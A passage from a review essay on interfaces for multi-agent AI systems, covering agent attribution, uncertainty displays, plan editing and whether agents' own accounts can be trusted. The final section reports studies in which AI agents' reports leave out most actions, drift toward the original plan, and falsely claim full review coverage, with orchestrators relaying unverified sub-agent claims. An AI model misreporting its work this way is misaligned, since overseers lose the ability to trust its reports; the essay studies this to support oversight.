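Rapp and colleagues conclude that distinct avatars may give users a clearer understanding of the system without adding to their workload. The interviews suggest that avatars are promising, but each interviewee had used only one version, so nobody compared avatars with text directly, and one researcher coded all the interviews. Unlike the other versions, the one with separate avatars also split the answer into one output per agent, so participants may have liked the separate answers more than the avatars. A version with separate answers under plain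 text labels would have helped distinguish the effect of the avatars from that of the separate answers.

The interviews can't support the paper's further suggestion that avatars help people calibrate their trust. Interviewees described feeling more or less confident, but nobody compared their confidence with whether the answers were right. Some of their reasons are worrying because they relied on how the agents were described. One person trusted an answer more because they had read that a "factual information" agent had worked on it, and another took the word "specialized" as confirmation that the information was sound. The brief text also had opposite effects on two people, reminding one that answers might be wrong and making the other more confident because several agents had taken part.

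One user who saw the agents as separate avatars reasoned that an answer is probably true "if all the angles check out". But these agents shared a model, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. Rapp and colleagues warn that seeing agents agree may raise users' trust through social influence.

### What the null result can show

The lack of significant differences between the four versions does not mean that attribution is useless. All four indicated which agents had taken part, and no group used the system without that information. The results would look much the same whether even the brief text helped or none of the versions did.

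The researchers also did not set how reliable each agent was, so there is no correct pattern of trust to compare the ratings with. If they had made the fact-finding agent right 60% of the time and the analysis agent 95%, they could have checked whether people who saw separate avatars trusted the analysis agent more.

The study also measured trust by self-report, with a questionnaire about the system as a whole, and did not measure reliance. The hypotheses were that avatars and extra detail would raise trust, so a display that made people believe more wrong answers could have counted as a success. The study does suggest that designers shouldn't expect a large gain in satisfaction or trust from changing how they present the agents' names. Rapp and colleagues add that paid online participants may have cared less about the explanations than professionals whose jobs depend on the result.

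### One assistant or a choice of four

An earlier comparison seems to favour a single voice. In *One Agent Too Many*, Clarke, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024) built two prototypes using four voice assistants that predate the current generation of language-model agents: Amazon Alexa, Google Assistant, SoundHound's Houndify and Ford's Adasa, which answers questions about cars. One For All sent each question to all four assistants and read out the reply that best matched the question. In Agent Select, the user had to pick an assistant before asking.

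Nineteen people recruited through a computer science department tried both One For All and Agent Select, asking questions in ten areas such as weather, flights and shares. One For All scored 86 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, against 56 for Agent Select. Participants also judged that One For All answered 71% of questions correctly, against 57% for Agent Select.

Both differences were statistically significant, but they are weak evidence about attribution. Agent Select made people choose an agent, which is extra work that a label on a finished answer doesn't require. Nobody in the study had used Adasa before and only one person knew Houndify, so many choices must have been guesses. One participant complained of not knowing what each assistant could do. One For All also chose from four replies to every question, while a person using Agent Select got only one. A fairer test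 of attribution would compare One For All with an otherwise identical version that added a label such as "this answer came from Adasa".

Such a label might have been useful when One For All chose badly. In a separate test, Clarke and colleagues gave it 320 requests written by online workers. When one request asked what "LKA" (lane-keeping assistance) meant, Adasa explained it correctly, but One For All returned Houndify's reply, "Didn't get that". A driver who heard only this reply would conclude that the system couldn't answer. If she knew the reply came from Houndify, she could ask Adasa. But such cases were rare. Crowd workers rated 87.2% of One For All's chosen replies as acceptable or better, compared with 87.9% of the replies that people picked as the best.

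Clarke and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which people reported more confusion when they talked with several chatbots than with one. Confusion is a real drawback, but the smart-home experiment by Lopez and colleagues shows that the number of voices can also change how people spread their trust, which a usability score would not measure.

### Several agents behind one robot face

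Several agents are especially easy to mistake for one when they share a robot body. Schömbs, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Body, Many Minds*, explored this in a three-hour workshop with seven experts in human-computer interaction. The workshop used a Furhat, a robot head with a projected face that can switch between characters. An orchestrator and three sub-agents, described as creative, logical and affective, each had their own face and voice.

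The experts watched a researcher talk to the robot about planning a birthday party, coping with exam stress and settling a conflict at work. The robot ran in three modes:

- In opaque orchestration, the orchestrator did all the talking and any consultation with the other agents stayed hidden.
- In direct delegation, it announced a handoff and a sub-agent took over the conversation.
- In transparent orchestration, it consulted each sub-agent aloud, with the head turning as the speakers changed, and then gave the user the reply that it judged best.

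The experts thought the right mode depended on the task. Direct delegation seemed to suit complex, formal tasks, such as planning an office event, and opaque orchestration seemed to suit everyday or emotionally sensitive requests. They thought transparent orchestration was needed when a user asks the orchestrator to explain its answer. One expert warned that showing several agents discussing a simple question could make the system look incompetent. If so, showing which agent did what could lower trust even when no agent has made a mistake.

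The group disagreed about how much to reveal. Most wanted the robot to announce handoffs aloud, and one wanted to know which agent was handing over the work and which was receiving it. Another cared more about the progress of the task, and a third feared that users would feel overloaded. The group preferred a signal that an agent was currently using a tool over a display of every available tool. They generally wanted to see when an agent had created a sub-agent, and some suggested marking the sub-agent as unfamiliar and possibly in need of closer watching.

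Most of them wanted users to be able to join in as well as watch, and some found it exclusionary to hear the agents confer without being able to interrupt. If the manager in the cargo bike case overheard the search agent mention two sales figures, it would help her more if she could stop the orchestrator there and ask why they differ.

These are the opinions of seven specialists who watched somebody else use the robot. Schömbs and colleagues did not measure understanding, trust or reliance, and they plan to run user studies next. The workshop is most useful for suggesting that the best amount of attribution may change with the task, which Rapp and colleagues did not test.

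### What the builders want to see

People who build multi-agent systems often decide how much to show about which agent did what based on who will see it. For *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*, Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Microsoft employees who had built such systems and used them in their own work. Eight had technical jobs, such as software developer, and five had non-technical ones, such as product manager. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, June 2026) also reports 13 participants with the same split of roles, nine hours of recordings and 89 codes. The two papers apparently draw on the same interviews, so their agreement does not count as independent confirmation.

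The developers wanted traces for their own use. One wanted to know what an agent knew each time it made a decision, because that is where "some corruption could happen". Another said a log should show what information the agents fetched and why, how they picked a tool, and how they interacted with each other.

Several participants thought summaries were more suitable for end users. One said users need a clear explanation of how the system works and its strengths and weaknesses. Another wanted products to list what they can't do as well as what they can. One thought it was still too early to show the inner workings to the general public. But another participant wanted both developers and users to be able to follow the agents' communication step by step.

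One of them also proposed that the interface should match the way the agents work. If the agents talk to each other in a group, the user should see a scrollable group chat, and if they follow a business process, the user should see a diagram of the steps. A colleague objected that agents talking to each other is no reason to make the interface a chat.

The "catch-22" in the title of the 2026 paper concerns timing. Transparency matters for trust in the long run, but one participant thought that customers first want proof that a system works and demand transparency only after they have begun to depend on it. Another said that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. A team that waits until then may have no record of what the agents did.

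Developers can say what helps them debug, but their view of end users is second-hand. The participants all worked for one company, and their experience was with prototypes or internal tools. Naik and colleagues also invited 18 people from online developer communities but got only one reply, which they left out. The interviews did not test the claim that ordinary users do better with summaries, though it is plausible and fits the robotics experts' fear of overload.

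### Showing goals first

*OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) proposes a compromise in which the user sees goals by default and agents only when something needs attention. It is a design for an interface backed by an orchestrator. When a user asks for a trip to San Francisco, the system breaks the request into goals such as a flight, a hotel and an itinerary, which the user can correct before work begins. The orchestrator then assigns the tasks to sub-agents, and the interface hides these assignments unless the user opens them.

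While the agents work, a component called the verifier checks each goal against conditions that the system wrote down at the start. Some conditions are hard, meaning that the result must meet them, and the rest are soft preferences. The verifier reports whether the goal has been achieved, and it also computes a satisfaction score:

$$S = \frac{\text{hard conditions met}}{\text{all hard conditions}} + \lambda \times \frac{\text{soft conditions met}}{\text{all soft conditions}}$$

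The factor $\lambda$ sets the weight of the preferences. The score can mislead a user who sees it alone. For a trip with four hard conditions, two preferences and $\lambda = 0.5$, a plan that meets every hard condition and no preference scores 1. A plan that breaks one hard condition and meets one preference also scores 1 (0.75 + 0.25), although it may be unusable. Users therefore also need the separate report on whether the goal has been achieved.

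If two goals conflict, for example because the flight clashes with an evening show, the interface flags them and opens a panel showing which sub-agents are involved. The user can compare suggested repairs, with their predicted cost and risk, while unaffected agents keep working. The interface shows this attribution only when the user has a decision to make, so it doesn't distract them at other times.

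The design depends on the verifier noticing the problem. With a condition such as "the report gives last year's sales and names a source", the verifier would accept 65,000 from the press release, and the manager would never see a warning. Requiring two sources to agree would catch the problem, but somebody has to think of that requirement in advance.

Zhou describes the system but leaves testing it on users to future work. The case for putting an orchestrator between people and agents rests partly on earlier research showing that the effort of directing several groups of robots grows at least in proportion to their number. Zhou also cites Clarke and colleagues to claim that users consistently prefer orchestration to handling several agents directly. That single study, in which 19 people had to choose among unfamiliar voice assistants, is not enough to support "consistently".

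### Letting users edit the plan

A plan shows which agent will do what while there is still time to change it. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces AMBIPOM, which draws the plan as a diagram of boxes and arrows. Each box shows a sub-task, its assigned agent, its inputs and outputs, and a log once it has run. The arrows show which results feed into which steps. The agents specialize in search, code, mathematics and common-sense questions.

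Users can change a box by hand or ask the system in words to redo the whole plan. AMBIPOM also lets them select part of the plan and ask for changes only to that part. They can also have the system merge several boxes or split one in two. In the cargo bike plan, the manager could split "find last year's sales" into a search and a check against another source.

Thirteen people at an industrial research laboratory tried AMBIPOM and a simpler version that allowed only manual edits and requests to redo the whole plan. With each version, they worked on four questions that needed several agents, such as how far apart two sports stars were born. For each question, they started from a plan that could contain errors and had to repair it and produce the right answer.

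Contrary to the researchers' expectation, participants made slightly better plans with the simpler version. But the extra tools had other benefits. Requests about a selected part of the plan reduced the number of exchanges needed, and automatic merging and splitting took less mental effort than doing the same by hand. Participants mixed the methods, often describing a broad change in words and then fixing details by hand. They saw asking to redo the whole plan as easy but risky, and one compared it to rolling dice.

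Both versions showed the plan and the assigned agents, so the study compares editing tools and can't show whether seeing a plan is better than seeing none. The 13 participants were also frequent users of language models who worked in the laboratory, and with so few people, a slight difference in plan quality may be due to chance.

Directing users to the faulty part of a plan may not be enough to fix it, because a repaired part has to fit the steps around it. In a separate test without human participants, He and colleagues damaged correct plans, told a model how to repair them, and ran the repaired plans on mathematics problems. When the model rewrote the whole plan, 84% of the final answers were right. When it saw and rewrote only the selected part, the rest of the plan stayed intact, but accuracy fell to about 55%. Showing it the full plan while it rewrote that part raised accuracy to 66%.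 A manager who correctly blames the search agent may therefore still need to have the later steps redone.

Ten of the 13 participants preferred to inspect the plan before running it, while the other three ran it early and used the failures as a guide. As a group, they started out sceptical, rating their trust in language models at 3.6 out of 7 and their habit of verifying answers at 5.3. Even so, they examined intermediate results carefully only at first, and later, as they tired, they accepted outputs that looked plausible. Sessions lasted between 70 and 171 minutes, longer than most people would spend supervising agents at a stretch, but a manager with many reports to read may also stop opening the logs. A plan at least lets her do some checking early. If she adds an instruction to compare the two sources before the agents start, the conflict between 40,000 and 65,000 can come to light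 before another agent uses either number.

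## How should the uncertainty of several agents be shown?

Even if the manager knows that the 65,000 came from the search agent, she has to decide how much to doubt it. If the system has estimated how uncertain the number is, using one of the methods described earlier, the developer must choose how to display that estimate. Most experiments on this choice involve a single AI system, so they show how people read one signal on its own rather than several at once.

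### How people read one system's uncertainty

Chatbots rarely display a confidence score, so users infer confidence from the prose. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works with 301 people. In the first experiment, 122 of them read language models' answers with ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the probabilities the models had assigned to those answers. Those probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. The readers' estimates scored 0.59 to 0.60.

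The second experiment varied how sure the models said they were (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and used answers of three lengths. Readers were more confident in answers that expressed more certainty and in longer answers, although longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers may therefore trust a cargo bike sales figure more when it comes in four fluent pages than in a single line.

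To estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence, Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the two happened to match. In that subset, participants were better calibrated and better at spotting errors. This is a simulation, since nobody used a system that worked this way. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not get more accurate, probably because few knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old.

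A hedge can fail by making people doubt correct answers as much as wrong ones. In 2024, Kim and colleagues compared confident answers with answers that began "I'm not sure, but", and two later papers describe the result differently. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports that the hedge lowered people's confidence and acceptance without improving accuracy. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that it reduced reliance when the model was wrong, and that an impersonal version ("there is an uncertainty, but") worked less well. The difference matters because a hedge that lowers acceptance of all answers also leads users to reject correct ones. Both papers also report related experiments.

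Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with an AI answer; four answers were right and four were wrong. Participants could click the links in the answer or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step in a diagram of the reasoning, or individual words shaded according to how low a probability the model had assigned them.

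None of the displays made people more accurate (all four groups got between 62% and 66% right). The shaded words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73% but didn't lead people to reject more of the wrong answers. The scores for each step reduced the estimated rate of clicking links from 56% to 32%, and of searching the web from 34% to 25%. The researchers suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge reliability without outside help, but even if so, their accuracy didn't improve. The displays also differed in their graphics and in how they estimated uncertainty, so the level of detail may not explain these results.

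Colours and numbers can lead people to different choices even when the underlying estimates are the same. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, had 104 people choose standard replies to customers' emails with the help of an AI ranking. Half saw a decimal score for each reply and half saw a traffic light. For two of the ten emails, the right reply was ranked second:

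| Scores of the top two replies | Lights | Right with decimals | Right with lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 96% | 84% |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 66% | 88% |

When scores are shown as decimals, one reply always has the higher score. When both replies had a yellow light, users had to choose for themselves, and most chose well. But two emails are weak evidence for a general rule. They differed in difficulty, all participants saw them in the same order, and a third email, on which the AI was right, also produced a difference that Markus and colleagues can't explain.

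### Judging an agent whose actions are hidden

The experiment by Poelitz and colleagues comes closest to the manager's position, because most participants had to judge an agent without seeing what it had done. The experiment used recordings of a puzzle in which a person sees the target pattern and the agent sees the pieces. The person might ask for "the pink piece" when there are several. The agent places one and reports back, often by repeating the person's vague words.

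The researchers showed 210 people these exchanges and asked whether they would accept each move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. Only 36% of the moves were right. Each participant saw one of five versions:

| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and an exact description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
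| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges placed by the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

People who saw only the original message could not tell right moves from wrong ones at all. An exact description of the piece reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points without reducing acceptance of right moves, although it contained no estimate of confidence.

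Well-placed hedges helped further, but the researchers placed them using the correct answers, which no product could do. The benefit shrank when the model's own uncertainty determined where they went. The model hedged 42 moves, of which 29 (69%) were wrong, hardly better than the 64% expected from hedging at random. Acceptance of the right moves it hedged fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of the wrong moves it didn't hedge was slightly higher than when there were no hedges (62% against 56%). This small gap fits the worry that people who have seen some warnings will take the absence of one as reassurance.

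Better calibration alone would not solve this. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example of a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. Reducing its errors to 5% by withholding its least confident answers would also remove more than half of its correct ones. If a display showed those low-confidence answers with warnings instead, users would learn that most warnings are false alarms.

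### Six displays for the cargo bike report

When a system has several agents, the developer must also decide whose uncertainty to show. The table applies six options to the manager's report, using the invented reliability figures from earlier sections.

| Display | What the manager might see | Closest test with users |
|---|---|---|
| One combined figure | "84% likely to be correct" | One score for a medical answer (Villavicencio and colleagues) |
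| A figure for each agent | Search 95%, analysis 90%, writing 98% | Gauges whose aids had known reliabilities |
| Marks on doubtful passages | "65,000" and "30% growth" in shaded text | Shaded words in a medical answer (Villavicencio and colleagues) |
| The weakest step, with its reason | "Least certain: last year's sales. A trade association gives 40,000." | Descriptions and hedges from one agent (Poelitz and colleagues) |
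| Disagreement between agents | "One search agent found 65,000 and another found 40,000." | Several AI descriptions of one image |
| A question when doubt would change the action | "Sources disagree on whether the market grew. Does your decision depend on it?" | How often models ask, though not how users respond (Poelitz and colleagues) |

### One figure or one for each agent

Multiplying the agents' scores gives an inaccurate combined figure when their errors are related, so the developer has to compare estimates with the outcomes of whole tasks. The combined figure helps the manager decide only whether to use the report as it stands. An 84% chance that the report is correct may be high enough for a routine briefing but too low for a decision about a new factory. The figure doesn't show which parts are likely to be wrong, so a manager who wants to check the report has to check all of it.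 Unless the system estimates the risk for each report, the figure also describes reports in general, and a report based on five consistent sources could get the same 84% as one based on two conflicting sources.

Separate figures based on each agent's past average can lead users to check the wrong agent. In the cargo bike case, the manager would see 90% beside the analysis agent and check its arithmetic, which is correct. The search agent, shown at 95%, made the mistake. An estimate made for this report might identify the right agent, but not if the search agent finds the same press release every time it runs.

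She would also have to work out what the three numbers mean for the report. The average is 94% and the lowest is 90%, but the report is only 84% likely to be right. The gauge experiments are another reason for caution, because accurate figures for each aid did not prevent spillover.

Marusich, Files and colleagues argue in *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts* that large "systems of systems" should track and convey confidence along several dimensions at once. All of them work at the US Army Research Laboratory, where the typical user weighs many AI systems and data feeds whose reliability may change by the minute. They describe a scheme that sorts doubtful information into eight categories: corrupt, incomplete, inconsistent, questionable, imperfect, disjoint, imprecise and inaccurate. The scheme ties each category to a source and can weight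 it by its importance to the task.

In this scheme, the two sales figures would be "inconsistent" and the press release perhaps "questionable". These labels are more useful to the manager than a percentage because she can see from the first that she needs to compare sources, and from the second that she needs to find out who wrote the press release. The drawback is the number of values she may have to read, since three agents and eight categories make 24 possible values for one report. Marusich and colleagues themselves note that people struggle to take in many numbers at once, and that even experts misread graphics that show uncertainty.

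The paper offers training as part of the answer. In one experiment it cites, people used displays of a bus's uncertain arrival time to choose when to leave for it, and their choices improved as they got feedback. An experiment that gives users a new display for 20 minutes may therefore underrate that display. However, the manager will seldom get such feedback on a market report. The paper is a position paper that supports its proposal with other people's research and does not test a multidimensional display.

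### Marks on doubtful passages

Marking uncertain claims in the text lets the manager see the doubt while reading. The system needs an uncertainty estimate for each claim and has to keep it attached while later agents rewrite the text. Shading words according to the orchestrator's own token probabilities is easier, but it would leave "65,000" unshaded because the orchestrator only copies that number and so gives it a high probability.

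Suppose the search agent's doubt about the sales figure of 65,000 survives the handoffs. The 30% growth depends on that figure, and most of the four-page report depends on the growth. If the interface shades everything affected, nearly the whole report is shaded and the manager has no obvious place to start. If it shades only the sales figure, the conclusion looks safe. A sensible compromise would be to mark the sales figure strongly and each claim derived from it faintly, with a link back to the figure.

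*Addressing Uncertainty in LLM Outputs for Trust Calibration* (Armstrong, Anderson and colleagues, in the design journal *Visible Language*, 2025) contains the most developed proposal for marking doubtful passages. The team worked with a laboratory that serves US intelligence agencies, whose analysts have begun to use summaries written by language models. From about 150 sketches, they chose eight kinds of mark: strikethrough, transparency, a pattern like television static, a coloured fill, background patterns, blur, zigzag underlining and font weight. Most of these grow stronger as the doubt increases.

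The team judged the eight marks by whether they conveyed the severity of the uncertainty at a glance, made sense on reflection, left the text legible, and were easy to build with ordinary web technology. The team thought that the background patterns and zigzag lines gave no immediate impression of uncertainty, and that differences in font weight might be too subtle for people without design training. Strikethrough, static and blur made a passage almost unreadable at full strength until the user moved the pointer over it, although the most doubtful passages are the ones an analyst most needs to read. Only transparency has no clear failing on any of the four criteria.

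Marks also carry meanings. Armstrong and colleagues note that strikethrough presents uncertainty as a mistake. Crossing out a figure that has an 80% chance of being right is therefore misleading. Analysts still preferred simple marks such as strikethrough and transparency, according to *Developing visual conventions for explainable LLM outputs in intelligence analysis summaries*, an account of the project by one of its designers. The team collected opinions through interviews, surveys and informal user testing. These opinions are evidence of what analysts find clear and pleasant, but not of whether the marks help anyone catch errors. In the medical experiment, shading words did not help people catch errors.

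The marks are part of a larger proposal, the Multiple Agent Validation System (MAVS), which has ten features and three virtual agents that help an analyst check a summary. Its four prototypes are an interactive simulation with a scripted scenario and three videos of imagined future interfaces. In one video, the analyst talks with an analytic agent and an evaluative agent, so that the analyst associates each with a distinct expertise. The designer's account lists analysts' reactions to different types of uncertainty as a question for further study.

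MAVS comes with a list of five such types. A summary may contain a misread term, a mistake about what a word such as "they" refers to, a hasty conclusion, a joke or lie taken seriously, or a claim without evidence. The list covers only doubts that the summary introduces, not those already in the sources. The cargo bike error does not fit the list well, because the 65,000 has a real source, nobody misread it, and the press release is neither a joke nor an obvious lie. The manager needs to know that the sources disagree. The framework the team started from included disagreement as a type of uncertainty, but the MAVS list does not.

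### The weakest step and its reason

The system could report the one step most likely to have spoiled the result, and why, instead of marking every doubtful passage. This may not be the step with the lowest confidence. The manager can ignore a market share in a footnote that the analysis agent is only 60% sure of, but not the sales figure that the search agent is 80% sure of, because the whole report depends on it. The system therefore has to estimate how likely each step is to be wrong and how much the conclusion would change if it were.

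The second estimate can be simple to get, since the orchestrator can ask the analysis agent to repeat its calculation with 40,000 in place of 65,000. The result changes from 30% growth to a 20% fall, so this step matters, whatever probability anyone assigns to it. If the rival figure were 64,000, growth would be 28%, and the manager would lose little by not hearing about it.

The message is useful because it includes a reason. "A trade association gives 40,000" directs her to a specific source that she can open in a few minutes, while a hedge without a reason would worry her and give her nothing to check. The puzzle experiment indirectly supports including the reason, since the exact description of a piece helped people reject wrong moves without making them suspicious of right ones.

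The system should take the reason from the search record, not from an explanation the orchestrator writes afterwards. This display works only if an agent found the conflict. If the search agent had opened only the press release, the step would look sound.

Naming one step as the weakest can make the others seem safe. Even if the manager corrected every mistake by the analysis agent, about 7% of her reports would still contain an error from another agent. In a run of twenty steps of similar reliability, even the weakest accounts for little of the risk. The system could then name the two or three steps that matter most, or tell users that no single check would help much.

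### Agreement and disagreement between agents

Developers can also have two agents do the same job and show the manager whether their answers match. Comparing the answers is simple, since the system only has to group them by meaning, but it has to run the full search twice.

A mismatch between agents is useful because it doesn't depend on either agent's self-reported confidence. If one agent reports 40,000 and another 65,000 for the same quantity, at least one of them is wrong. People seem to use such conflicts readily. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* examined the effect of giving blind and low-vision people several AI descriptions of the same image. According to a summary of the study, inconsistency between the descriptions was their main reason for calling a claim unreliable. People who got a single description relied mostly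 on a lack of detail, which would not have helped them question a figure as precise as 65,000. Participants disagreed on how to show the support for a claim: five preferred to see which model had made it, four wanted a percentage, four wanted no indicator, and two preferred words.

Two agents can give different figures without either being wrong, however. One may have counted bikes sold to customers and the other bikes delivered to dealers. The display should therefore show how each agent interpreted the question. Otherwise, the manager may spend an hour trying to work out which figure is wrong when both are correct.

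Agreement is harder to interpret. Suppose two agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. When they agree, the chance that they are right is

$$\frac{0.64}{0.64 + 0.04} \approx 94\%$$

The agents' agreement has justifiably raised the manager's confidence from 80% to 94%. Now suppose the agents always fail on the same questions. They agree every time and are right 80% of the time, so the second agent costs more to run without giving the manager any reason to be more confident.

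Real agents are likely to fall somewhere in between. Let $q$ be the share of questions that each agent gets wrong and $b$ the share that both get wrong. Both are then right on a share $1 - 2q + b$, which gives

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{1 - 2q + b}{1 - 2q + 2b}$$

With $q = 0.2$, the results for 1,000 questions are:

| How the errors are related | Both wrong | The agents agree on | Right when they agree |
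|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40 | 68% | 94% |
| Partly shared | 120 | 84% | 86% |
| Fully shared | 200 | 100% | 80% |

When agents share more of their errors, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. A user who judges a system by how rarely its agents disagree would prefer the one in the bottom row, where the second agent is useless.

Agreement between agents can be more misleading on open questions. If a wrong agent is equally likely to give any of ten wrong numbers, two independent agents will rarely make the same mistake, and a matching answer is right more than 99% of the time. Two agents that both report 65,000 therefore look very convincing. But if both took the number from the same press release, their agreement shows only that they copied it correctly.

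Two agents can make the same error for several reasons. They may run on the same model, or on different models trained on much the same data. They may open the same page at the top of the search results. The orchestrator may have misunderstood the request and passed both of them the same wrong question. Using models from two companies rules out only a shared model. Telling one agent to search official statistics and the other to search trade publications makes them less likely to open the same page. Similarly, if the evaluative agent in MAVS runs on the same model as the analytic agent, it may approve mistakes it would have made itself.

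A developer can measure how much two agents' errors overlap by running both on tasks with known answers and counting how often they are wrong together. The interface could then use the test results in a message such as "Two agents agree. In tests, answers they agreed on were right 86% of the time." This is more informative than two green ticks, though the figure holds only for tasks like those in the test.

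Leaving users to draw their own conclusions is risky because agreement among agents also puts social pressure on them, as the experiment by Lee and Lee showed. The experiment measured changes of opinion, and the size of the effect may differ for facts that users can look up, such as a sales figure. For facts, a display could counter some of the pressure by showing the number of sources instead of the number of agents. For example, if three agents relied on the same press release, the display could say "one press release, read by three agents" instead of "three agents agree", so that users can see how weak the evidence is.

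### Asking only when it matters

The last option is to hide an agent's uncertainty unless it would change what the user does, in which case the system asks the user a question. This option takes the least attention from the user, but the system needs the most knowledge because it has to predict what the user will do with the answer.

Suppose the manager will expand her factory if the market is growing. The expansion earns $G$ if the market grew and loses $L$ if it shrank, and the chance that it grew is $p$. If she does nothing, she gains and loses nothing. Settling the matter before she decides is then worth

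$$\min\big(pG,\ (1-p)L\big)$$

With $p$ = 70%, a gain of €600,000 and a loss of €900,000, she would go ahead without further research, but settling the question first would be worth €270,000 on average, which justifies a good deal of checking. If she only needs a sentence for a newsletter, $G$ and $L$ are close to zero, and the same doubt isn't a good enough reason to interrupt her.

The orchestrator doesn't know $G$ or $L$. The manager has at least a rough idea of them, but she doesn't know which sales figure is right. If the orchestrator asks her "Should I use 40,000 or 65,000?", she can't give an informed answer, and a busy user will probably pick the number she was hoping for. The orchestrator should instead ask what she plans to do with the report, or whether "market" means bikes or money.

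Current models may not ask for clarification often enough for this to work by itself. In the puzzle recordings that Poelitz and colleagues replayed, GPT-4.1 asked about 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 about 6.2% and GPT-5 about 16.7%. GPT-5 asked roughly twice as often when the original system had chosen the wrong piece as when it had chosen the right one. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 asked too rarely to tell whether they asked at the right moments.

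The models' own uncertainty was also a poor signal for when to ask about some kinds of ambiguity. It rose steadily as instructions became vaguer. But when the researchers added pieces that looked like the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50% in one comparison while uncertainty barely changed, because the models often switched to a look-alike and were about as confident in it. A system that asks only when it is uncertain might therefore ask about the vague word "market" but not about two plausible sales figures.

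If the system raises no doubts about a report, the manager can't tell whether there were no serious doubts or whether the system missed them or rated them unimportant. A link to a short list of the doubts the system left out would let her review them before she commits to the factory.

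## What can stand in for seeing the agents' actions?

The manager could easily ask the orchestrator whether the search agent looked at more than one source for last year's sales, and it would answer in a sentence. But a model generates that answer, just as it generates the plan an agent announces beforehand and the summary it writes at the end. Several studies from 2026 compared such accounts with what the agents did.

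### What agents' accounts leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers had used coding agents on their own projects. The sessions averaged about 60 tool calls each. The agents' final reports referred to about one action in eleven, and a language model that read only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the list of actions.

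Some omission is reasonable, since a summary with 60 entries would be too long. The measure also overstates the gap because it matches each statement to at most one action, so "I updated the tests" counts for one edit even if it took six. More worryingly, neither figure depended on whether the session later needed human correction, so users couldn't treat a thin report as a warning sign. Reports also became more like the agent's original plan as its actions departed from it. If the manager approved a plan that included a check against a second source, she might later read that the search agent had done the check when it had skipped it.

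Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether agents' reports of their own work are true. They gave agents built on twelve models five file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked each agent to describe the scope of its review. Tracking software counted a file as seen if even one distinctive line of it reached the agent. Even by this standard, agents left at least one file unseen in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed full coverage. It did not mention the gap in 27.5% and admitted it in only 19.6%.

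Claude Opus 5 admitted the gap in 25 of its 61 incomplete runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 3 of 59. Agents that made the false claims missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had touched every file. Requiring agents to delegate to sub-agents increased coverage, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. Smyth and colleagues also cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 can relay sub-agents' claims to users without verifying them. The answer to the manager's question might therefore be the search agent's own claim, reworded by the orchestrator.

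She might also ask which agent was responsible for a mistake. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents' judgments of responsibility are related to their behaviour. The study paired 800 agents, all running on Llama-3.3-70B, for a game that 764 people had already played. Each player chose one of nine places to look for food, and places with more food had a higher risk of predator attack. The pair went to the midpoint of their two choices and shared the result. Each player then divided the credit or blame between itself and its partner.

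People and agents both moved towards their partners' choices, and both claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures. People who gave more weight to their partner when choosing also tended to show less of this self-serving bias (*r* = −0.25). Among agents the correlation was −0.15, and it shrank to −0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero, after controlling for the distance between the partners' choices. An agent's statements about responsibility were therefore almost no help in judging how it compromised.

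The contrast with people is smaller than it sounds, because a correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation. Like people, the agents took more responsibility when they had made the riskier choice, so their answers were not arbitrary. The experiment also used a single, fairly old model, and the researchers set its attitudes to risk by prompt. Okada and colleagues warn against relying on self-reports alone to oversee agents. Smyth and colleagues tested much newer models on practical work, and their evidence supports that warning more strongly than the game does.

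An agent's stated confidence is also a self-report, with the calibration problems described earlier. A user who can't watch the agents needs evidence beyond what the agents report about themselves.

### Records made by the software

The program that runs an agent can log every tool call as it happens, including the query, the page opened and the file changed. The agent doesn't write this log, so anyone with access can check the agent's account of its actions against it.

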